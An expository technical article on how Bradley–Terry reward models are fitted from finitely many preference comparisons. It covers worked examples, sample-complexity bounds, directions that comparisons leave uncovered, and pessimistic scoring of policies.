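# Epistemic uncertainty in reward models learned from finitely many preference comparisons

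## How preferences are inferred from comparisons, and what stays unknown

A reward model is a function that scores options by how much people will probably prefer them. Engineers fit one to a record of human choices, then train a robot or a language model to act in ways that get high scores. The record usually consists of comparisons, in each of which one person judges one of two options to be better. The record is finite, and many scoring functions fit it about equally well, but they can differ sharply on options that nobody compared. The reward model's epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty about which function is right that comes from missing data and that suitable data would remove.

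The wider practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its standard form for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The uncertainty starts to matter in the last step, because training a policy (the rule by which a robot or language model acts) towards high scores also pushes it towards mistakenly high ones.

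Developers collect comparisons because people find them easy to make. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert argues that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) adds that stating a preference is often far easier than giving a calibrated score.

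Statisticians worked with preference comparisons long before they were used to train machines. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable uses. The Bradley-Terry model, now the most widely used, goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. They asked people to choose between short video clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a neural network to the choices and trained the agent on the network's scores.

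### Routes past a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates how an objective can go wrong by leaving something out. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands near the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

The robot's owner would rather not write the objective by hand, so she looks at pairs of routes and says which she prefers. Each route is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory on which its reward may depend. The routes in this example have two, the time a route saves and the clearance it leaves between the robot and the vase, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

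reward = w₁ × time saved + w₂ × clearance

The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the owner cares about each feature. To keep the arithmetic short, we restrict each weight to −1 (she dislikes the feature), 0 (she is indifferent to it) or 1 (she likes it). The learner can measure both features on any route but must infer the weights from her choices.

Real studies often have the same form with more features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) scored a simulated car's trajectories on staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding a collision, and inferred each person's weights from that person's choices. The idea of writing an item's strength as a weighted sum of measured variables is older; Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits one such version to A. Springall. In a language task, the option is a response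 to a prompt, and the features are numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the response. According to Liu and colleagues, the language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. Nobody chose them or can easily say what each one measures, but a reward model that takes a weighted sum of them uses the same arithmetic as the robot's.

### The formula and the loss

People who face the same choice twice do not always answer the same way. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by making the chance of each answer depend on the gap between the two rewards. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of options A and B,

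P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Hamilton and colleagues also write the model in an equivalent form that gives each item a positive strength. A's chance of winning is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths, and the reward is the logarithm of the strength. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other.

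When the reward is a weighted sum, the gap is too:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in time saved) + w₂ × (difference in clearance)

Together, the two differences form the pair's feature difference, A's features minus B's, which is all the formula uses about the routes. Comparing two slow, wide routes therefore gives the same information about the weights as comparing two quick, tight ones if the feature differences match.

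Fitting usually means looking for the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. In practice a computer minimises a quantity called the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(the chosen option preferred to the other)

and which it adds up, or averages, over the dataset. If a candidate reward function gave the owner's actual choice a probability of 0.73, that comparison adds 0.31 to the candidate's loss. Had she chosen the other way, it would have added 1.31. Liu and colleagues observe that with a weighted sum of features the whole exercise reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with feature differences as the inputs.

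Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because the constant cancels in the difference between two rewards. We therefore can't learn from comparisons alone whether a route is worth 3 or 103. In language tasks, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so even a different constant for each prompt cancels. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. The unknown constant doesn't affect a choice between options, because the same option still scores highest. It can still confuse someone who estimates uncertainty from the spread of scores across several trained reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating such uncertainty, therefore adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

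### One comparison, then ten

A maximum-likelihood estimate is a single function, and it doesn't show how many others fit nearly as well. The Bayesian method assigns a probability to every candidate function, starting with a prior set before any comparison. After each comparison, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. Katz and colleagues used this method with a prior that treated all weights in their search space as equally probable.

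The prior assigns a probability of one third to each value of w₁ and, independently, to each value of w₂. The owner compares two routes that differ by one unit of time saved and have equal clearance, and she picks the faster one. The probability of that choice is 0.73 under a weight of 1 on time saved, 0.5 under a weight of 0, and 0.27 under a weight of −1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, so one comparison makes the higher weight somewhat more likely but doesn't rule out any of the three.

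Suppose she now judges ten such pairs and picks the faster route in eight. Each choice of the faster route multiplies the odds of weight 1 against weight −1 by e, about 2.72, and each choice of the slower route divides them by e. After eight faster choices and two slower ones, the odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1. The odds of weight 1 against weight 0 are only about 6 to 1, because an indifferent owner is much more likely to pick the faster route eight times in ten than an owner with weight −1.

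| Wins for the faster route | w₁ = 1 | w₁ = 0 | w₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 73 of 100 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | below 10⁻¹⁹ |

If w₁ can be any real number, its maximum-likelihood estimate after the ten comparisons is 1.39, the weight at which the formula predicts eight wins in ten. After only the first comparison, which was a win, there is no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for a finite estimate when each item has its own strength. However the items are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Small datasets can easily violate this condition.

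### Doubt about the weights and noise in the labels

After ten comparisons the learner still cannot predict the owner's next choice with much confidence, and there are two causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may give even odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process itself, and no amount of study removes it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it. In preference data the aleatoric part is label noise, the randomness in the judgements.

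A comparison has both kinds of uncertainty, like the toss of a coin whose bias nobody has measured. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of someone who has tossed such a coin a thousand times and knows its bias well, though the next toss is as random as ever. Likewise, even a learner who knew for certain that w₁ is 1 would see the owner pick the slower of two such routes 27% of the time.

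*RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to measure the split, writing the variance of the next label as the sum of two terms. The epistemic term measures how much the candidates' predicted probabilities differ, and the aleatoric term is the average of the randomness that each candidate predicts on its own. For a pair of routes one unit of time apart, the variance before any data is 0.250, of which 0.036 is epistemic and 0.214 aleatoric. After the ten comparisons, the epistemic term has fallen by four fifths to 0.007, while the aleatoric term has barely moved, to 0.204, and would settle at 0.197 if the weight were certain to be 1. Most of the uncertainty about any one label was therefore noise from the start, so someone who looked only at how often the model predicts labels correctly could miss nearly all of what the learner had gained.

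Label noise can be heavy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. The paper suggests that training needs additional samples before such noise averages out.

Noise of this exact form also carries information about how strong a preference is. An owner who never wavered would pick the faster route every time, whether her weight were 1 or 2, so the learner would discover the direction of her preference but not its strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would pick the faster route 73% of the time with a weight of 1 and 88% with a weight of 2, so the learner can estimate the weight from the frequencies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward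 Learning* that, with unlimited data, such noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. They add that the result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise.

Human judges may not meet this assumption. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95, however large the gap. Xing (2026) notes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a nearly even split of votes may mean either that two options are close in value or that the judges cannot easily see the difference between them, and we cannot in general distinguish these cases from choices alone. If the vase is in a dim corner of the video, an owner who cares about it will appear indifferent to clearance, and collecting more labels from the same video will not correct the mistake. Pukdee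 and colleagues show that when the formula is wrong, fitting it to enough data finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, averaged over the kinds of pair in the data.

The list of features may be wrong too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right family of models as epistemic, because better information could in principle remove it. In the driving study by Katz and colleagues, adding a fifth feature, supplied by a neural network, to the four hand-written ones improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by between 2% and 21%. Four features were evidently too few for some of them. In the robot example, the learner has both the correct formula and the complete list of features, but the difficulties that follow still arise.

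### What the comparisons leave open

In all the pairs so far, the two routes had equal clearance, so the formula multiplied w₂ by zero. The probability of each choice was therefore the same for all three values of w₂, and the posterior probability of each value is still one third. After a million comparisons of this kind, the learner would know the owner's attitude to speed almost perfectly but would still have learned nothing about whether she minds about the vase.

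Reporting a single number can hide this uncertainty. The average of −1, 0 and 1 is 0, so a reward model that reports average weights gives clearance a weight of zero, just as it would if the owner had shown in a thousand comparisons that she did not care about it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a simulated robot that had a version of this problem. The robot inferred a person's preferences from the state in which she had left a room. In one room, the vase stood far from any route she would sensibly have taken. The algorithm gave breaking the vase a weight near zero, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal.

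That problem looks easy to fix, since anyone who checks the data will see that clearance never varied. The problem is harder to spot in a second dataset, where every pair differs by one unit in both features, so that one route is always both faster and further from the vase. Suppose the owner's true weights are (1, 0), meaning that she values speed and is indifferent to clearance.

The reward gap in each of these pairs is w₁ + w₂, so the learner can find out only that sum. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both sum to 1 and give the faster, safer route a 73% chance of winning each comparison. They start with equal probabilities, and Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number after every answer, so they remain equally probable after any number of comparisons. After eight wins in ten, each has a posterior probability of 0.30, while (1, 1) has 0.26 and most of the rest belongs to the three combinations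 that sum to zero. As the data grow, the probabilities of the other combinations approach zero, and those of (1, 0) and (0, 1) approach one half each.

Suppose the robot then finds a new route that is five units faster than its usual one and passes five units closer to the vase, a feature difference of (5, −5). Under weights of (1, 0), the new route is better by 5, and the formula gives a 99.3% chance that the owner would prefer it. Under (0, 1), it is worse by 5, and the chance is 0.7%. Averaged over the posterior, the chance that the owner would prefer the new route is 50%.

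A prediction of 50% would also be correct for two identical routes, since the owner has no preference between them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting that illustrates how the two cases differ. A forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% that is very uncertain for lack of data. For the identical routes, the uncertainty is all label noise. For the route past the vase, it is almost entirely epistemic, since each of the two surviving candidates makes a confident prediction and one of them is badly wrong.

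Testing the fitted model on fresh comparisons from the same source would not expose the problem, because both candidates give identical predictions on every pair in which speed and clearance rise together. Pukdee and colleagues guarantee that fitting recovers the true choice probabilities when the Bradley–Terry model is right, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of pair that occur in the data. A maximum-likelihood fit cannot determine the individual weights either, because any two weights with the right sum minimise the loss. Which weights the software returns depends on matters such as its starting point or a penalty on large weights.

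Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity causes no trouble when all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in use. The unknown additive constant is harmless for this reason. The ambiguity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) matters as soon as the robot has to decide about the new route, although it would be harmless if the robot only ever met routes on which speed and clearance rose together.

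No compared pair differs along the direction that trades speed against clearance unit for unit, so that direction is uncovered. Changing the weights along it cancels out of every compared reward difference, and the general proof needs only this cancellation. Liu and colleagues state that, for reward models of this form, comparisons can identify only the weight directions that affect reward differences. A person can find the uncovered direction by eye when there are two features, but when a network computes thousands of them, researchers have to estimate the remaining uncertainty instead, for instance by training an ensemble of reward models or adding a Bayesian layer to a single one.

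The uncertainty about the new route is still epistemic, because different data would remove it. If the owner judged one pair with a feature difference of (5, −5), her answer would shift the odds between the two candidates by a factor of e¹⁰/e⁵, or 148, whereas a million more answers of the old kind would leave the odds even. For reward models in general, the example raises the questions of how fast comparisons reduce the uncertainty they can reduce, and what uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons people collect.

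## Theory of how fast the uncertainty shrinks

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error in a fitted reward model shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this for the maximum-likelihood estimate in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the d features are known, that the n labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that no option's feature vector is longer than L, and that the true weight vector is no longer than B. The fitted weight vector must also be no longer than B.

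### How the bound measures error

The bound measures an error in the weights by its effect on the compared pairs. Let xᵢ be the feature difference of the i-th pair, and let e be the estimated weights minus the true ones. Then e · xᵢ is the mistake in the predicted reward gap for that pair. The covariance of the feature differences is the d-by-d matrix

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n

and the size of the error, in the norm that this matrix induces, is

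‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe) = √(average of (e · xᵢ)² over the n pairs)

This norm is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that people compared. In the robot dataset where every pair differs by one unit in both speed and clearance, weights that are off by (0.2, −0.2) have an error of zero in this norm, because the two mistakes cancel on every pair. The predicted gap for the new route past the vase, which has a feature difference of (5, −5), is still wrong by 2. If half the pairs had instead traded one unit of speed for one of clearance, the same error would have had size 0.28. A guarantee in this norm therefore limits the error only on the kinds of pair in the data, and Zhu and colleagues prove separately that a policy trained on the fitted weights can perform badly however large n is.

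Their Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖e‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a constant whose value the proof doesn't give, and γ depends on how one-sided the choices can be. The number λ matters when the data leave some direction uncovered. Adding λ times the identity matrix to Σ makes the measured size of every nonzero error positive, but it introduces the extra term λB² and adds no information about the uncovered direction. With the λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest, the bound implies only that the error in a wholly uncovered direction is at most some multiple of B, which is little more than they assumed at the start. If the data cover every direction, λ can be zero.

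### Why a square root

The average logistic loss, plotted against the weights, is shaped like a bowl. Its lowest point would be at the true weights if the data were unlimited, but with n comparisons, the randomness of the labels tilts the bowl slightly and moves the lowest point away from them.

The proof bounds the gradient of the loss at the true weights from above and the curvature of the loss from below. The gradient is an average of n independent terms, one per label, each with mean zero, so its component in any one direction is typically of order 1/√n. Adding the squares of its d components gives a total length of order √(d/n). For a given gradient, the minimum of the loss is closer to the true weights when the curvature is higher. Since the curvature is at least γ, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order √(d/n)/γ.

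Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For example, suppose the robot owner's weight on speed is 1 and the two options in every pair differ by one unit of time. The textbook large-sample formula then gives the learner's estimate of that weight a standard error of 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.11 after 400.

The number of features enters in the same way. The simulated car had four hand-written features and LLaMA 7B computes 4,096, so the same bound on the error takes about a thousand times as many comparisons for the language model. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes relatively few more comparisons for the language model, because log(1/δ) rises only from 3.0 to 6.9, which is small next to 4,096.

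The result builds on work on ranking. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied items that have no features, only an unknown quality, such as teams in a league. This becomes a case of the problem above if we give each item its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The matrix Σ is then the Laplacian of the comparison graph, which records which items people compared and how often. Shah and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that depend on this graph, and Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to arbitrary features. The lower bound applies to every estimation method, so no fitting procedure can beat the square-root rate in the worst case. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later tightened the lower bounds for ranking.

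### The price of one-sided choices

The constant γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a large reward gap. At a gap of g the slope is 1/(2 + e^(−g) + e^g), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.197 at 1 and 0.0066 at 5. Where the curve is flat, quite different gaps give almost the same choice probabilities, so labels provide little information about the size of the gap.

Lemma 3.1 as printed uses the slope at a gap of LB:

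γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

Each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB, and the proof in the paper's appendix takes γ as the slope at 2LB. This makes γ 0.105 at LB = 1 and 0.000045 at LB = 5. Because the bound multiplies n by γ², raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed by about 5.3 million. Taking the slope at LB instead gives a factor of about 870, which is too low.

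Neither figure is a forecast of what a real fit would need. The proof combines the flattest slope any pair could have with the largest noise any label could have, but the slope is flattest where the owner's choice is nearly certain, and her labels hardly vary there. For pairs one unit of time apart, raising her weight from 1 to 5 also raises the gap from 1 to 5. The bound's requirement then rises 870-fold, while the large-sample formula, which uses the actual noise at each gap, gives a 30-fold rise for the same standard error.

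### Too few comparisons

The large-sample formula also fails when data are scarce. After a single choice of the faster route, the robot's learner had no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The same happens whenever some set of weights gives the chosen option the higher reward in every comparison. Each doubling of those weights widens every reward gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

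When a model has many features, some choice of weights usually fits every label in a small dataset. If the feature differences of d pairs are linearly independent, some weights will produce any d reward gaps we choose, so a model with 4,096 features can fit the labels of 4,096 such pairs perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Strong preferences also make a perfect fit more likely, because they make the answers more consistent. An owner with a weight of 1 on speed has only a 4% chance of choosing the faster option in all of ten pairs that differ by one unit of speed, but an owner with a weight of 5 has a 51% chance of doing so in all of a hundred.

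For items without features, Ford proved in 1957 that wins in both directions across every split of the items are not only necessary for a finite estimate but also sufficient, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recounts. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that nobody can check this condition before the results are in, and they look for designs that make it likely to hold. A simple bound in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives a feel for the numbers. For ten items whose rewards span a range of 2, with every pair compared equally often, it guarantees a finite estimate with probability 84% at 50 comparisons per pair and 99% at 75. At 20 per pair it guarantees nothing. (The bound is crude, since it asks for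 each item in a pair to win at least once.)

Two common remedies are to cap the length of the weights and to put a prior on them. Both use an assumption to make up for missing data. Zhu and colleagues cap the length at B. When the uncapped estimate would be infinite, the capped one has length exactly B, so its length is set by the choice of B. A prior has a similar but weaker effect, and after a single comparison the estimate mostly reflects the prior. For example, after one choice of the faster route, the most probable weight is 0.40 under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, and 3.4 under one with standard deviation 10.

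### What noisy choices add

Label noise slows learning, but under the Bradley–Terry model the learner needs it to estimate the strength of a preference. Choices without noise can still show how the owner trades one feature against another. If her weights are 1 on speed and 0.5 on clearance, she accepts a route one unit faster as long as it passes less than two units closer to the vase. By offering trades on either side of that point, the learner can find the ratio of her weights to any precision, but not their scale, because weights of 10 and 5 would lead to the same choices.

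When choices are noisy, some pairs are much better than others for estimating the weights. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of a comparison, which measures how much one label is expected to sharpen the estimate. For a single feature it is p(1 − p)x², where p is the probability of the choice and x is the feature difference. It is therefore zero for two identical routes, even though the owner's choice between them is the hardest to predict. With a weight of 1, a pair one unit apart supplies 0.197. The information peaks at 0.44 for a pair 2.4 units apart, where the owner would pick the faster route 92% of the time, and drops to 0.0045 at ten units. The best pairs differ clearly in the feature but still leave some chance that the owner picks the slower route.

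Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result in a different setting, which readers could easily mistake for a theorem about label noise. An observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. In the running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Needless treatment incurs a loss of c and a missed heart attack a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. The observer knows these probabilities and wants to infer c. Decisions about doubtful cases near the threshold reveal c, but decisions about patients who are certainly having a heart attack, or certainly not, don't help because every sensible doctor would make the same ones whatever the value of c.

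By their Theorem 4.2, observing log(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions is enough to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the error doubles the number to 148 rather than quadrupling it, because this doctor never errs at random, so one decision rules out every threshold that contradicts it. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If no case is ever in doubt, then for every method there is some value of c at which its error is at least ε at least half the time, however many decisions it observes.

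In this theorem, the doctor is uncertain about the patient, but her judgement isn't random. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that noisy comparisons are informative, which depends on the form of the Bradley–Terry model. In both settings, choices near the point of indifference reveal a trade-off and obvious ones don't. The fast rate also requires the observer to know which facts the doctor takes into account. Otherwise, Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee needs a number of decisions that grows as 1/ε², so halving the error once again takes four times the data.

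### Errors that more labels leave in place

The results so far assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. They drew 16 random items and used a small two-layer neural network to define their true rewards, all between −1 and 1. They then trained a network of the same design on between 128 and 131,072 simulated comparisons. In the valid condition, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they shifted the choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, but the true reward remained the best Bradley–Terry approximation. The table gives their averages over five runs. We added the errors expected under the square-root rate, given the starting error in the valid condition.

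| Comparisons | Reward error, valid model | Square-root prediction | Reward error, invalid model | Probability error, valid model | Probability error, invalid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.245 | 6.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.061 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.150 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
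| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error falls in both conditions, which fits the theory because both have the same target. It ends lower under the invalid model, probably by chance, given the spread between runs. The final error in the predicted choice probabilities is 6.6 percentage points with the invalid model and 2.8 with the valid one. Part of the 6.6-point error would remain even with unlimited data, because no Bradley–Terry model can match the true probabilities in that condition.

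The reward error also fell far more slowly than the square-root rate. At that rate, the 1,024-fold increase in comparisons would have cut the error 32-fold, but it fell about 2.5-fold with the valid model and 3.5-fold with the invalid one. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, which covers more general reward functions, typically gives a slower rate, but even that rate would have cut the error 5.7-fold.

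This is consistent with both theorems, because they give only upper bounds. A bound can start far above the actual error and fall quickly while the error falls slowly. The reward here was also nonlinear, and training ran for a fixed 200 passes through the data, so it may not have found the best fit. Still, the experiment suggests that we shouldn't use the square-root rate to extrapolate a network's error from a small dataset to a large one.

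Mistakes in the features are another source of error that labels don't remove. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that can't observe the state of the world directly. It has to infer the state from noisy signals with a learned model of how the world works, and it computes each trajectory's features from what it infers. If the robot's camera misjudges distances, for example, the clearance it records for each route will be wrong, and the owner's answers will seem to be about routes she never saw. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the weights by a sum of three terms:

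- a statistical term of order √d/(ρ√n), where ρ plays the part of γ
- a mismatch term, proportional to the error in the inferred states
- a regularisation term, which comes from the small multiple of the identity matrix that they, like Zhu and colleagues, add to the covariance.

Only the statistical term falls as people supply more comparisons. With the regularisation the theorem prescribes, the other two terms are of the order of the square root of the state error. The statistical term reaches that level once the number of comparisons is of the order of one over the state error. After that, the way to improve the guarantee is to improve the model of the world. Zolnouri and Cayci caution that this analysis splits up an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that the actual error stops falling there.

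Long trajectories also make the statistical term worse. The reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so the largest possible gap grows with the number of steps, and ρ shrinks exponentially with that gap.

### Neural networks

These theorems are little help in working out how many labels are enough for the reward models that language-model developers train. Suppose we treat LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features as fixed, take LB to be 1 and set the unknown constant C to 1. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the typical mistake in a reward gap is 1.9, although no true gap can exceed 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 37 million comparisons. A reward model's actual error may well be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

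The features aren't fixed in practice either. Zhu and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, could also adjust the features while fitting the reward. The reward is then no longer a weighted sum of known quantities, and it is unclear whether d should be the number of features in the last layer, which is 4,096, or the number of parameters that produce them, which is in the billions.

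Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. The term depends on how quickly the reward's gradient changes with the parameters, and it is zero when the reward is a weighted sum. They leave open how to remove it. They also show that the true parameters still minimise the loss when data are unlimited, so the term may reflect a weakness in the proof rather than a real lower limit on the error.

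Zolnouri and Cayci extend their result to neural networks in another way, using networks to model the world while keeping the reward linear. Their proof relies on "lazy" training, in which the parameters move so little from their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The proof therefore doesn't cover networks that learn new features during training.

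## Theory of what more comparisons cannot settle

The square-root bounds limit a reward model's error only on pairs like those people compared. On other pairs, more comparisons may not reduce the error at all. The proof is short for the case where no compared pair differs along some direction.

### Directions that no comparison touches

Suppose the combination of features u is uncovered, so that u · xᵢ = 0 for the feature difference xᵢ of every compared pair. Then for any weights w and any number t,

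(w + tu) · xᵢ = w · xᵢ + t(u · xᵢ) = w · xᵢ

The reward gap in every comparison stays the same, so the probability of every label and the likelihood of the whole dataset do too, however large the dataset is.

For the posterior, split the weights into a part v at right angles to u and an amount t along u. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior p(v, t) by a likelihood L(v) that doesn't depend on t, so the likelihood cancels once we fix v:

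p(t | v, data) = p(v, t) L(v) / ∫ p(v, s) L(v) ds = p(t | v)

Given the other weights, the learner's beliefs about t therefore stay exactly at the prior.

The qualification "given the other weights" is needed because comparisons can change beliefs about an uncovered direction, though only through an assumption that ties it to a covered one. In the robot example, no weight could exceed 1. If the comparisons had shown that the weights on speed and clearance sum to 2, both would have to be 1, so the learner would also know their difference.

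The gaps on the compared pairs determine the gap on a new pair if its feature difference z is a weighted sum of the xᵢ. Otherwise, some uncovered direction u has u · z ≠ 0, and adding tu to the weights changes the predicted gap by t(u · z), which we can make any number by choosing t. A thousand comparisons cover at most a thousand independent directions, so a model with 4,096 features still has at least 3,096 independent uncovered directions.

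Sometimes the comparison needed to resolve an ambiguity is impossible in the available environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who can give unlimited, noiseless feedback in one environment. It proves that the reward stays ambiguous if a second environment allows feature differences outside the span of those possible in the first. The paper illustrates this with two gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from cell to cell, that have the same two features and the same true reward but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one layout leaves more candidate rewards consistent with the feedback than it does in the other, and some of the extra candidates lead to bad behaviour in the other layout.

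### One misleading label

Real datasets may cover a direction thinly rather than not at all. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every option and has a weight only because their setting requires the weights to sum to zero.

| Option | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
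| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.04 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.14 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one is between a₂ and a₃, which differ only in the first. The learner therefore learns about the first weight from only one label. Option a₃ is better than a₂ by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model the judge still picks a₂ with probability 0.269.

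When that happens, the maximum-likelihood fit makes the first weight about as large as the cap on the weights' length allows. We calculated the learned rewards in the table for this case, assuming 10,000 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues' cap of 2 and a correct estimate of the second weight. The first weight comes out at 1.36 instead of −1. Any positive value would do the same harm, because it ranks a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. A policy that takes the highest-scoring option then takes a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 in true reward compared with a₄, the best option. Another million comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would make the estimate of the second weight more precise but would not correct the first.

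Theorem 3.9 states that the maximum-likelihood policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but one step of the printed proof holds only for n above 500. That step bounds the second weight, which is unnecessary because the sign of the first weight alone determines whether the policy chooses badly. In small datasets the cap can force a trade-off between the two weights, but by our calculation the misleading label still leads to a bad choice at least 97% of the time. The theorem therefore holds, with an expected loss above 0.26 for every n.

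Few extra comparisons are needed if someone knows which pair to compare. Increasing the number of comparisons of a₂ with a₃ from one to eleven reduces the chance that most of them are misleading from 27% to about 5%.

### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score each policy by the lowest reward it could plausibly have. The learner starts with the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ and collects all the weights within a distance f of them, where f is the error bound from Lemma 3.1. For each policy, it finds the weights in this set under which the policy does worst. It then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. When the reward is a weighted sum, the score has a simple form:

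score = (φ − v) · ŵ − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

Here φ is the policy's average feature vector and v is a reference vector, discussed below. The second term is a penalty that is large when φ − v points in a direction that the comparisons cover thinly.

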